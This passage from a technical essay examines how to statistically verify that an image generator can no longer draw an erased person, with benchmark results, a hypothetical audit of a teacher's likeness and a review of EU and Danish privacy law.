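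A better set would include weaker likenesses. The tester could apply the erasure method at several lower strengths and keep the images in which people who know the target still recognise that person. The faces would range from nearly intact at the lowest strengths to damaged at the higher ones. This would also show how far the method can distort a face before the recogniser fails to match it to the target.

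#### Controls for "never learned"

The ideal control for hypothesis 2 is a generator trained without the target, but training one is usually too expensive. The tester can instead use altered names, or the names of real people who became known only after the developers collected the training data. Comparing portraits generated from these real names with photographs of the people shows how much a name alone can reveal about a face. Some of these people's pictures may have been in the training data under other captions, so the tester should check whether the generator already draws them consistently.

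These controls also define the relevant population. In a robbery, this is the people who might have been in front of the camera. For a generator, it is the faces the generator would invent for similar prompts. Alper and colleagues found that invented faces tend to fall into a few stock types, so they are not a random sample of humanity. If the target resembles one of those types, high scores will be common even if the generator never learned the target, and the likelihood ratio should be lower.

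The control images should also have the same kind of damage as the images being tested. If an eraser blurs every face it draws, the tester should run the hypothesis 2 prompts through the altered generator too. Otherwise, the ratio may partly measure the difference between sharp and blurred images.

#### When neither hypothesis is true

The two hypotheses don't cover every possibility. A generator may have learned the target and still hold information about them, but no longer be able to render them. A ratio below 1 favours "never learned" over "can render", but it doesn't rule out this third explanation.

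Redirection creates another. The tester then needs a hypothesis that the generator draws only the replacement, with the replacement's own pictures as controls.

Comparing the target with the replacement instead of strangers can reverse the conclusion. In the example with distorted faces, a score of 0.30 favoured the target over strangers by a ratio of 4.5. Suppose the replacement's own pictures also average 0.30 against the target, with the same standard deviation of 0.10. The ratio for the target over the replacement is then 0.6. The face does resemble the target, but the replacement explains the resemblance slightly better. Tok's least similar replacements had an average similarity of 0.29 to the target, so this can easily happen.

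### Why the tester can't multiply the ratios

If several pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten images with a ratio of 12 each would give a combined ratio of about 62 billion. That figure is meaningless for images from one generator, because they are not independent.

The images have too much in common. They come from the same weights and often the same prompt, and the tester compares them all with the same photographs. If a generator that never learned the target happens to produce a face like the target's for that name, it may do so in all ten images, and the tenth would then add little evidence to the first. The problem is worse for distilled generators, whose images vary less.

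For bell curves of equal width, the effect is easy to calculate. If every pair of images has the same correlation *ρ* under both hypotheses, then for *n* images

ln LR (combined) = (sum of the separate ln LRs) / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the ten images have a combined ratio of about 94, and with a correlation of 1 it is 12, the same as for a single image. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer similarly note that the result of combining several recognition systems depends on the correlation between their scores. A tester who scores the same images with ArcFace and AdaFace therefore can't multiply the two systems' ratios either.

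Forensic researchers have ways to avoid this problem. Morrison suggests averaging the ratios from repeated measurements of one recording, then calibrating the average as a new score. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues combine all the frames of a video into one embedding, giving the better frames more weight, and make a single comparison.

An erasure tester could treat all the images of one person from one generator as a single case, give it one summary score, and calibrate that score on cases from the control generators. The highest image score in the case would be a better summary than the average, which can hide rare leaks. The highest score tends to rise with the number of images, so the control cases have to contain the same number of images as the case being tested.

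An experiment with 25 images of each of 100 people provides only 100 cases for calibration, not 2,500. If all 100 people were erased from the same generator at once, even those cases are not fully independent.

### What validation would require

No published study appears to have validated likelihood ratios for deciding whether a generator can still render a person. In the closest work, *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) calculated ratios for whether a picture is real or a deepfake. They fitted smoothed curves to a detector's scores for real and fake images, calibrated the resulting ratios, and tested them on separate videos from the same collection. The ratios favoured the wrong hypothesis in about 7% of one type of case and 9% of the other.

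Guo and colleagues also limited how extreme a ratio could be, based on how much data they had. Their upper limit is a ratio of about 98 if the published bounds are base-ten logarithms, as is usual. An erasure test would need a similar limit, because 100 calibration cases could never justify a ratio in the millions.

To validate the method for erasure, researchers would need many cases in which they know the truth. They could recruit volunteers whom the generator never learned. For half of the volunteers, the researchers would train a copy of the generator on the volunteer's photographs until it could draw that person, then partly erase the person. They would keep the cases in which friends still recognised the volunteer in some of the images. For the other half, they would apply the same erasure to a copy that had never learned the volunteer. A tester who didn't know which copies were which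 would calculate a likelihood ratio for each, using curves calibrated on other people, and the researchers would calculate Cllr from these ratios.

A good result would apply only to similar generators, erasure methods and prompts. It might not hold for a film star whose face the generator learned from thousands of captioned pictures, because a face added later from a few photographs may be easier to remove. The researchers could test this by including some celebrities and checking whether the ratios for known leaks were as well calibrated for them.

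Without such a study, ENFSI's rule would allow an assessment only if the tester could justify a number in some other way. The UK approach allows a statement in words. For example, a tester could report that the target's scores all fall within the range of the never-learned controls and below nearly all the scores for known weak likenesses. Readers could check that statement against the published scores.

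## How many images it takes to support a claim of absence

Whether a tester uses a threshold, a likelihood ratio or a panel of friends, the claim that nobody can generate the target any more is usually based on finding the target in none of the images tested. But a generator that produces the target's likeness once in every 1,000 images on average has a 78% chance of passing a test of 250 images.

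### What a count of zero leaves open

Suppose a share *p* of the generator's images are leaks, the images are independent, and the recogniser makes no mistakes. The chance that *n* images contain no leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 images, this is 8% at a leak rate of 1% and 0.6% at a leak rate of 2%. Finding no leaks in 250 images is strong evidence against a leak rate of 2%, but weaker evidence against 1%.

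By convention, testers rule out any leak rate that would give a count of zero less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that remains:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of 250 generated images shows the person, the upper bound on the true rate is 1.2% at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, a test of this size would find the person at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.2%, because that probability also depends on how likely the erasure was to work.

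A shortcut called the rule of three, which puts *p* at roughly 3/*n*, gives almost the same answer. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 250 images, 3/250 is again 1.2%. The shortcut is slightly too high for small samples. With 30 images it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

The upper bound on a specific person's leak rate depends on how many images are generated from that person's name. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, they generated 25 images for each. A celebrity with no leaks in 25 images could still have a leak rate of up to 11%.

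Finding one leak in 250 images, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the leak rate only from 1.2% to 1.9%. A result of zero leaks is much weaker evidence if the developer kept adjusting the eraser until a test produced it. If 20 versions all leak 1% of the time and the developer tests each on 250 images, there is an 82% chance that at least one version will show no leaks. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new images.

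### Missed leaks and false alarms

If the recogniser detects only a share *d* of the leaks, a count of zero gives an upper bound on *p* × *d*, so the tester has to divide that bound by *d* to get the bound on *p*. A bound of 1.2% becomes 1.7% at 70% detection and 4.0% at 30%.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. A recogniser that finds 140 of 200 known leaks has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could be as low as 64%, which would raise the bound to 1.9%. This calculation combines two bounds that each have 95% confidence, so the result has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.

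Dividing by *d* also assumes that the known leaks resemble the ones the altered generator would produce. If the recogniser always misses a certain kind of leak, testing more images will not reveal it.

At a false match rate of 1%, a recogniser will match 2.5 of 250 images on average even after a perfect erasure, and the chance of no matches is only 8%. A tester who uses such a loose threshold needs people to review the matches, and the detection rate then has to account for real leaks that the reviewers reject. At this threshold, ArcFace matched about 92% of Cooper and Farid's unmasked faces, and Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. If both rates applied to an erasure test, the combined detection rate would be 62%, and zero confirmed leaks in 250 images would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to 1.9%.

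### Images that share a prompt, a seed or a person

The bound assumes that each image is a fresh chance to find a leak. Images from one prompt are not, because a prompt that leaks once is likely to leak again. In one of their recovery tests, Farashah and colleagues generated 250 images from 50 prompts, using five seeds for each. With *m* images per prompt, the number of independent images that they are worth is about

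*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between images from the same prompt. It is 0 if they leak independently and 1 if either all of them leak or none do. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 250 images are equivalent to 83 independent ones, and the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.5% when none of them leak. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 50, and the leak rate could be as high as 5.8%.

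The standard celebrity test uses only five templates, so its one-person version has 50 images per template. In the worst case, these 250 images provide only as much information as five independent ones, and the bound is 45%. The real bound is probably much lower, since different seeds give different pictures, but a tester can't tell how much lower from a count of zero. The tester has to estimate *ρ* from a generator that does leak, such as one with a weaker version of the same erasure.

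Images also provide weaker evidence of absence when they share seeds or a reference photograph. The seed influences a picture's layout, so a tester who reuses the same five seeds for every prompt may keep getting the same few poses. If the only reference photograph is poor, the recogniser may miss every leak.

None of the 710 images in Tok's best condition matched the target, which would put an upper bound of 0.4% on the leak rate if the images were independent. But under the middle policy, all the matches came from two of the 30 people, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.36 between images of the same person. With that correlation, the 710 images provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 3.8%.

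That bound is for the average image. To estimate how many people the method fails for, a tester has to count people, and finding no failures among 30 people is still consistent with the method failing for up to 9.5% of people. This limit applies only to people like those 30, whom Tok chose because they had close lookalikes. Each of them had about 24 images, so the leak rate for any one person could be as high as 12%.

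When a test finds leaks, resampling gives an upper bound on the leak rate without a formula for the correlation between images. For Tok's middle policy, a tester would draw 30 people at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and calculate the leak rate across all the images of the people drawn. The tester would repeat this thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the results. This gives about 5.2%, compared with just under 4% if the tester wrongly treats the images as independent. For a test of one person, the tester would draw prompts instead of people.

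Resampling is unreliable when few people or prompts leak. About one in eight of the resamples above would include neither affected person and so give a leak rate of zero. If the test found no leaks, every resample gives zero, so the tester has to use the formula with the number of people or prompts as *n*.

### How small rates grow with use

A user who doesn't get the target on the first try can try again. If each image has an independent chance *p* of being a leak, the chance of at least one leak in *k* tries is

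1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The table assumes that the leak rate is as high as a count of zero allows.

| Images tested, no leaks | Highest leak rate | At least one leak in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

A test has to be much larger than the use it is meant to cover. To be 95% confident that the chance of a leak is at most 5%, a tester needs about 58 images without a leak for every attempt a user will make. Covering 100 attempts takes about 5,800 images, and someone who has downloaded the generator can easily make more than 100 attempts.

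If leaks are concentrated in a few prompts, as they were in a few people and photographs in Tok's eight-seed measure, the formula is wrong for most users. Someone who finds a leaking prompt can generate the likeness repeatedly, though users who repeat a safe prompt may never see it.

### Prompts outside the sample

However many images a test includes, its bound applies only to prompts like the ones the tester used. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of prompts for celebrities, with 16,000 for each of ten people. For each one, a language model wrote about 10,000 prompts by combining details such as clothes, posture and surroundings into scenes, such as Ariana Grande leaning against a sports car. The researchers translated 1,000 of these into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, adding 5,000 more. A program that searches for ways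 to recover the target produced the last 1,000.

The set is large enough to compare individuals. Receler, a method that adds a small trained module to the generator, had an average leak rate of 0.8% in English, but the rate was 5.8% for Elon Musk and no higher than 1.4% for anyone else. If Musk's images were independent, a test of 25 images would have a 22% chance of showing no leaks. For six of the celebrities the published rate is 0.000, but because of rounding this could mean as many as four leaks in 10,000 images.

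Translation had a much larger effect on Ablating Concepts (AC), which trains the generator to treat the target's name as some other concept. Its leak rate for Tom Cruise was 0.5% in English and 37.5% in the other languages. For Taylor Swift, it rose from 2.1% to 44.4%. Both names are the same in all six languages, so the difference must come from the surrounding words. With 10,000 English prompts, a tester could measure the 0.5% rate very precisely without learning anything about the rate in other languages.

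Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested 50 celebrities. For each person, they used one plain prompt with the name, plus five short and five long descriptions without it, and generated 30 images per prompt. The table combines their results with those of Moon and colleagues and shows how often GIPHY's detector recognised the erased celebrity.

| Generator | English scenes | Translated scenes | Plain name | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
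|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62.8% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| AC | 2.2% | 12.8% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

AC leaked less than ESD in the English scenes but nine times as much with plain names. The two teams used different celebrities and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, so the prompts may not be the only cause. Even so, someone who read only one of these studies could easily choose the wrong method.

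Wei and colleagues point out that the low figures for descriptions are weak evidence of erasure, because the unaltered generator seldom drew the right person from a description either. *MACE* reduced recognition by 97% for plain names but only by about half for short descriptions. With AC, the detector recognised the erased celebrities from descriptions more often than before. Recognition also rose for celebrities whom the researchers had not erased, so AC may have made faces clearer in general.

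Some indirect prompts are much better than a description at recovering an erased person. Liu, An and colleagues (2024) report in *RealEra* that asking for a still from *Mission: Impossible* could bring back Tom Cruise after an earlier method had erased him. One example doesn't establish a leak rate, but it suggests that testers should include film titles and roles. They should also include nicknames, because some celebrities, such as Belle Delphine, are known by more than one name. Wei and colleagues tested alternative names for objects but not for celebrities, on the grounds that proper nouns lack synonyms.

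In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) avoided prompts that never worked by first finding ones that made the original generator draw the target without naming that person. They then tried these prompts on 11 erasure methods, with Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel as the targets. Most methods withstood these prompts, although some failed for Trump.

The evidence for the successes is thin because the test used only five images per prompt. A prompt that produces no leaks in five images could still have a leak rate of up to 45%. Fuchi and Takagi acknowledge that using up to 100 images would make the results more reliable, and 100 images without a leak would lower that limit to 3%. They also counted an erasure as failed only if a captioning model and a separate detector both found the target, so a leak that either one missed counted as a success. A captioning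 model that declines to name real people would miss many leaks.

More recent studies vary other things, but with few people or few images of each:

- *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) used 2,000 images of ten erased celebrities, at eight levels of prompt complexity. If the images were evenly divided, each person had 25 per level. Training an eraser called ACE on varied prompts instead of just the name reduced the average resemblance score, as rated by a language model, from 29.45% to 13.53%. An average score doesn't show how many images were leaks.
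- Shi and colleagues, whose prompts each name two celebrities, erased only three people. Most of the earlier methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the target. In scenes like these, a tester who checks only the largest face may miss the target in the background.
- Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Genm*, describe the Genμ Challenge, a competition that tests direct, indirect and adversarial prompts. Its published baseline results cover objects, animals, art styles, scenes and actions, but no people.

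Mixing all types of prompt into one random sample can hide a weakness. If 1% of prompts are of a type that leaks 40% of the time and the rest never leak, the overall leak rate is 0.4%, and a test of 250 random prompts has a 37% chance of finding nothing. But someone who learns which type works will use it every time. A tester should sample each type separately and report a bound for each. With ten types and no leaks in 250 images of each, the tester can be 95% confident that every rate is below 2.1%. This is higher than the 1.2% bound for a single type tested alone, because ten bounds have more chances to be wrong than one.

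These bounds assume that prompts are chosen at random, so they don't cover someone who deliberately tries to recover the target. For that case, a developer can only report which recovery methods the testers tried, how many attempts they made and what access they had, including whether they could start from an image. The testers should also show that the same attempts work on the original generator. Moon and colleagues found that a search program's prompts recovered celebrities in less than 5% of images for every erasure method. But with the unaltered generator, the same kind of prompts produced a recognisable celebrity in only 43.7% of images, compared with 62.8% for ordinary English scenes.

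## What a claim of erasure should have to show

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the right to erasure in machine learning, points out that there is no standard way to verify that a trained model has lost one person's data. The table proposes requirements for claims of erasure from image generators. No standards body has adopted the proposal, but most of the requirements adapt existing practices in forensic examination or biometric testing. For example, the *Biometric Technology Report* (DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP, 2024), which the US Justice Department has since archived, recommends that police agencies set a minimum similarity threshold, guard against confirmation bias and keep test results for independent evaluation.

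| Proposed requirement | Existing practice | Closest erasure study |
|---|---|---|
| Name the claim and the inputs covered | Forensic examiners state their hypotheses | Tok, who calls the method redirection, not erasure of the generator's weights |
| Show that the original generator could draw the person | Laboratories run a sample known to be positive | Lu and colleagues meet this |
| Compare with control images | Examiners ask how similar strangers would look | None; Alper and colleagues made suitable altered names but tested no erasure |
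| Fix recognisers, thresholds and rules beforehand | Biometric testers calibrate before they score | Tok meets this for the threshold |
| Use a recogniser that played no part in the erasure | Police guidance calls for independent assessment | Tok, Cancino Estrada and colleagues and *IREU* meet this |
| Report images without a face separately | Biometric testers report failures to capture a face | Farashah and colleagues meet this, as does Tok |
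| Calibrate for people who resemble the target | NIST compares people of similar age, sex and origin | Tok tests close lookalikes but sets the threshold on other pairs |
| Give error rates by group | ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers this | None |
| Put an upper bound on the leak rate | Biometric testers use the rule of three | None, though Moon and colleagues used enough prompts for a tight one |
| Add blind human review | Forensic laboratories hide information that could bias an examiner | *IREU* used a panel but no control pairs |
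| Publish failures | Police guidance calls for records that outsiders can audit | Tok and Moon and colleagues partly meet this |

Tok's experiment probably comes closest to meeting the whole list, but it lacks a match rate for the targets from the unaltered generator, errors by group, an upper bound and human review.

Some of these gaps would take little work to close. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests each erased celebrity on 64 prompts kept out of training, which is good practice. It also checks four celebrities who weren't erased, including Gal Gadot, with 64 images each. If each test prompt produces one image and the classifier never recognises the erased person, the true leak rate could still be as high as 4.6%. That limit can be calculated in one line and printed beside the result.

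Control images and errors by group take more work, because someone has to make and score pictures of other people. The control images have to come from the generator being tested, but the group errors can come from earlier tests of the same recognisers on volunteers, so a developer doesn't have to measure them again for every request.

Researchers should also publish failed attempts to repeat other people's work. Tok tried to reproduce PIU, the method of Cancino Estrada and colleagues, from its published settings, but never got the generator to lose the target and keep everyone else. No official code was available, and Tok accepts that the reproduction may have been at fault. Even so, anyone thinking of relying on PIU would want to know about the failed attempt.

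### A specimen audit

In a hypothetical case, a schoolteacher named Marta Lind asks a company to stop its portrait generator from drawing her. The generator draws whoever appears in an uploaded photograph. The company uses ten photographs that Lind supplies to make the generator draw an invented face instead of hers. An independent auditor then tests the result.

The auditor starts by writing down the claim that when a user uploads an ordinary photograph of Lind to version 3.2 of the service, the resulting portrait doesn't show her. The claim doesn't cover edited photographs, written descriptions or people who can modify the software. Her name is irrelevant because the generator never learned it.

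Over two weeks, Lind takes 110 new photographs of herself in different places, clothes and lighting. Ten become reference photographs and 100 become inputs. The auditor will use ten seeds for each input to make 1,000 images.

The generator works from ArcFace embeddings, so the auditor picks two other recognisers. The auditor finds the 3,000 people most similar to Lind in a research collection whose subjects agreed to such tests. The auditor then sets each recogniser's threshold so that 30 of them (1%) match her. Lind's sister is not among the 3,000. The sister's photographs match in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the auditor will report this separately.

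Ten of Lind's colleagues agree to help, and five of them form a panel. The panel will review every image that either recogniser flags, and an image counts as a leak if at least three members say it shows Lind. The auditor deposits these rules with a third party before making any images with the altered generator.

The auditor runs the original generator on the same inputs and seeds to confirm that it could draw Lind. As a control, the auditor gives the altered generator the invented replacement face.

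| Generator and input | Images | With a detected face | Flagged as Lind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Lind's photographs | 1,000 | 996 | 969 |
| Altered, replacement face | 1,000 | 988 | 24 |
| Altered, Lind's photographs | 1,000 | 981 | 41 |

The auditor also needs to know how many leaks the test would miss, so the developer supplies copies of the generator with the erasure applied at lower strengths. The five colleagues who are not on the panel mark the images in which they still recognise Lind, and the auditor draws one of these images at random for each input photograph. This gives 100 known likenesses, many of them weak.

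The altered generator produced 19 images with no detected face. The auditor looks at them and finds that 16 really contain no face, while three show a head turned away. The panel then sees 344 images in random order, without knowing where any of them came from:

- the 41 flagged images;
- the three turned heads;
- the 100 unflagged images with the highest scores;
- the 100 known likenesses;
- 100 control images, including the 24 flagged ones.

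The panel recognises Lind in five of the 41 flagged images and in none of the turned heads, unflagged images or controls. With no mistakes in 100 controls, the panel's false alarm rate is probably below 3%, so false alarms are unlikely to explain more than one or two of the five leaks. All five leaks come from two input photographs, both showing Lind in profile.

The auditor counts photographs instead of images because images from one photograph tend to leak together. Two of 100 photographs produced a leak within ten tries. The exact binomial method, which works for any count, gives an upper bound of 7.04% on the leak rate for photographs like these.

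That bound has to allow for missed leaks. The recognisers flagged 94 of the 100 known likenesses and the panel confirmed 88 of those, so the measured detection rate is 88%. The true rate could be as low as 80%, which gives

7.04% / 0.80 = 8.8%.

Each of the two limits has 97.5% confidence, so the combined result has at least 95% confidence. The auditor also reports errors by group. In earlier tests on volunteers, these recognisers missed 7% of weak likenesses of women aged 35 to 50 and 5% of weak likenesses overall. They missed 6% of weak likenesses of Lind, so she is not an unusual case.

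The published finding reads:

> Version 3.2 can still produce Ms Lind's likeness from an ordinary photograph of her. It did so within ten tries for two of 100 photographs, both of which show her in profile. With 95% confidence, it would do so for fewer than 9% of similar photographs. The audit did not test edited photographs, written descriptions or modified software.

The developer could have described the same images as "successfully erased", since the recognisers flagged 4.1% of them, down from 96.9% before the erasure, and the panel confirmed only 0.5%. But Lind couldn't have learned from that phrase that a stranger with one of the two profile photographs would get her likeness in about one in four tries, or that nobody had tested descriptions.

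Even finding no leaks from any of the 100 photographs would not have justified the phrase, because the upper bound would still have been 4.5%.

The developer can also use the finding to see what to fix. The next audit will need new photographs, because the developer now knows where the old ones fail. The audit doesn't establish whether 9% is acceptable, though Lind and a regulator may each have a view on that.

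### What the law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right in certain cases to have an organisation delete their personal data. It doesn't explain how to prove that a person's face has been erased from a trained model.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives more detail in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It considers retraining the most effective remedy but accepts that the cost can justify a refusal, for example when a public figure asks a developer to remove them from a large language model. It recommends that developers of generative AI query the model with carefully selected prompts to find out whether it has retained someone's data. If they can't rule this out, they should tell the person, much as the published finding about Lind does.

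Lawyers disagree about how much Article 17 requires. Graßhoff and colleagues cite scholars who argue that it entitles people to full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has set a demanding test for the related question of when a model is anonymous, so that privacy law no longer applies to it. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data trained the model. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. The opinion doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

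Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks used in that test. The developer's records should show who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Erasing one person doesn't make a generator anonymous, because the test for anonymity applies to everyone in the training data. Under the opinion, a model designed to reproduce people from its training data, such as one tuned to mimic somebody's voice, is never anonymous.

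The opinion remains the EDPB's position, but it relies on 2014 criteria for anonymous data that the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* would update. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, says that EU negotiations over a wider package of digital laws have also touched on the GDPR's definition of personal data.

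The draft guidelines contain a close parallel to the never-learned claim. Suppose someone infers a fact about John Smith from a model. A tester can check whether the inference depends on Smith's records by comparing the model with a version made without them. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from information about the population at large. When that comparison is impossible, the developer can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough. Control images, such as portraits generated for altered names, serve a similar purpose.

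The draft also says that a technique for identifying people can be successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. By that standard, a low average over 100 erased celebrities is not enough if one of them is still easy to generate.

Lind's case may fall outside these rules. The user's photograph supplies her face, so a good likeness doesn't show that the generator has stored anything about her. She needs a law about what people may do with her likeness.

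In October 2026 Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. It still needed parliamentary approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year.

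The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), described an earlier draft of the Danish bill that would protect people until 50 years after their death. The draft relied on the Digital Services Act, which sets EU rules for removing illegal content from online platforms. In December, *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) also presented the Danish regime as a tool for takedowns. Such a law would help Lind after someone had shared a fake picture of her. Neither the Danish bill nor any other likeness law of 2026 appears to require proof that a generator can no longer draw someone.

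### Practical objections

The proposal would make erasure claims take more work to support, and most of that work would be done by people. Lind's audit needs roughly 5,000 images, including those from the weaker erasures. At two seconds each, a single graphics processor can make them in under three hours. The panel needs about an hour if its members spend ten seconds on each image. But Lind also has to take 110 photographs and find ten willing colleagues, and a company with thousands of removal requests can't organise this for everyone.

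A developer could audit a random sample of people in full and run an automated check on the others. It should tell the others that their result is based mostly on the sample and that their own erasure may have worked less well. CNIL allows developers to handle several requests in one periodic retraining, so an auditor could also test those people together. A small developer can also claim less, because the proposal limits what developers may say about an erasure, and they can always say that they changed the generator and have not tested it.

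A more awkward objection is that Lind has to hand over photographs of her face to prove that a generator can't draw it. Comparing embeddings to identify someone also counts as processing biometric data, which the GDPR restricts tightly. Article 11 does not oblige an organisation to collect extra information just to find a person in a model, but it lets people supply it themselves. Graßhoff and colleagues read the article as a ban on collecting such information, which goes beyond its wording. CNIL says that people may provide an image, which the organisation can use only to handle the request.

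Keeping the photographs with the auditor reduces the risk. The developer needs only the ten used for the erasure. The auditor can delete the rest after the test, although Lind would then have to supply new ones to test a later version. If she prefers not to share any photographs, the developer can still try to remove her, but nobody can support a claim of erasure with test results.

Publishing the result creates its own risk. If the report names Lind and mentions profile photographs, a harasser can learn from it which pictures to use. The public version should leave out her name, and the auditor should give the developer time to fix the leak before publishing. Access to the generator also needs care, because Graßhoff and colleagues report that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can sometimes reconstruct the removed data.

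Developers could also tune an eraser to a published test, adjusting it until the auditor's recognisers stop matching even if a friend would still see the likeness. The auditor should therefore publish the procedure but keep the photographs, the seeds and at least one recogniser secret. NIST already tests face recognisers on photographs that developers never see. The human panel is a further safeguard. The report should also state how many versions the developer submitted, because repeated attempts make passing by chance more likely.

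Because of this secrecy, it matters who does the testing. Developers have an interest in the result, regulators may not have enough technical staff, and outside researchers often lack access. Accredited laboratories would be the best choice, with regulators repeating a sample of their audits. The developer could pay for the audit, as long as it doesn't choose the laboratory.

A certificate should name the exact version it covers, since US police guidance asks vendors for results on the version an agency buys, not an earlier or adjusted one. This has limited value for downloadable generators, because copies made before the erasure can still produce images of the person. People further along the supply chain also make adapted copies that nobody tracks, which Graßhoff and colleagues call "models in the dark".

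The hardest disagreement is over whether an output filter counts as erasure. CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer shows that they work and that users can't get around them. It prefers general rules against producing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist can help outsiders work out who is on it. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) also expects developers to use output filters for sensitive data such as health information. It says that unlearning may become an alternative if it can one day guarantee deletion. Graßhoff and colleagues object that a filter doesn't remove anything from the model.

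Both sides have a point, but about different claims. Lind wants the service to stop producing her face, and a filter that passed the audit would do that just as well as retraining. The filter wouldn't support the never-learned claim or help with a downloadable generator. A company that relies on a filter should say that its service blocks the person's likeness, and keep the word "erased" for changes to the generator itself.
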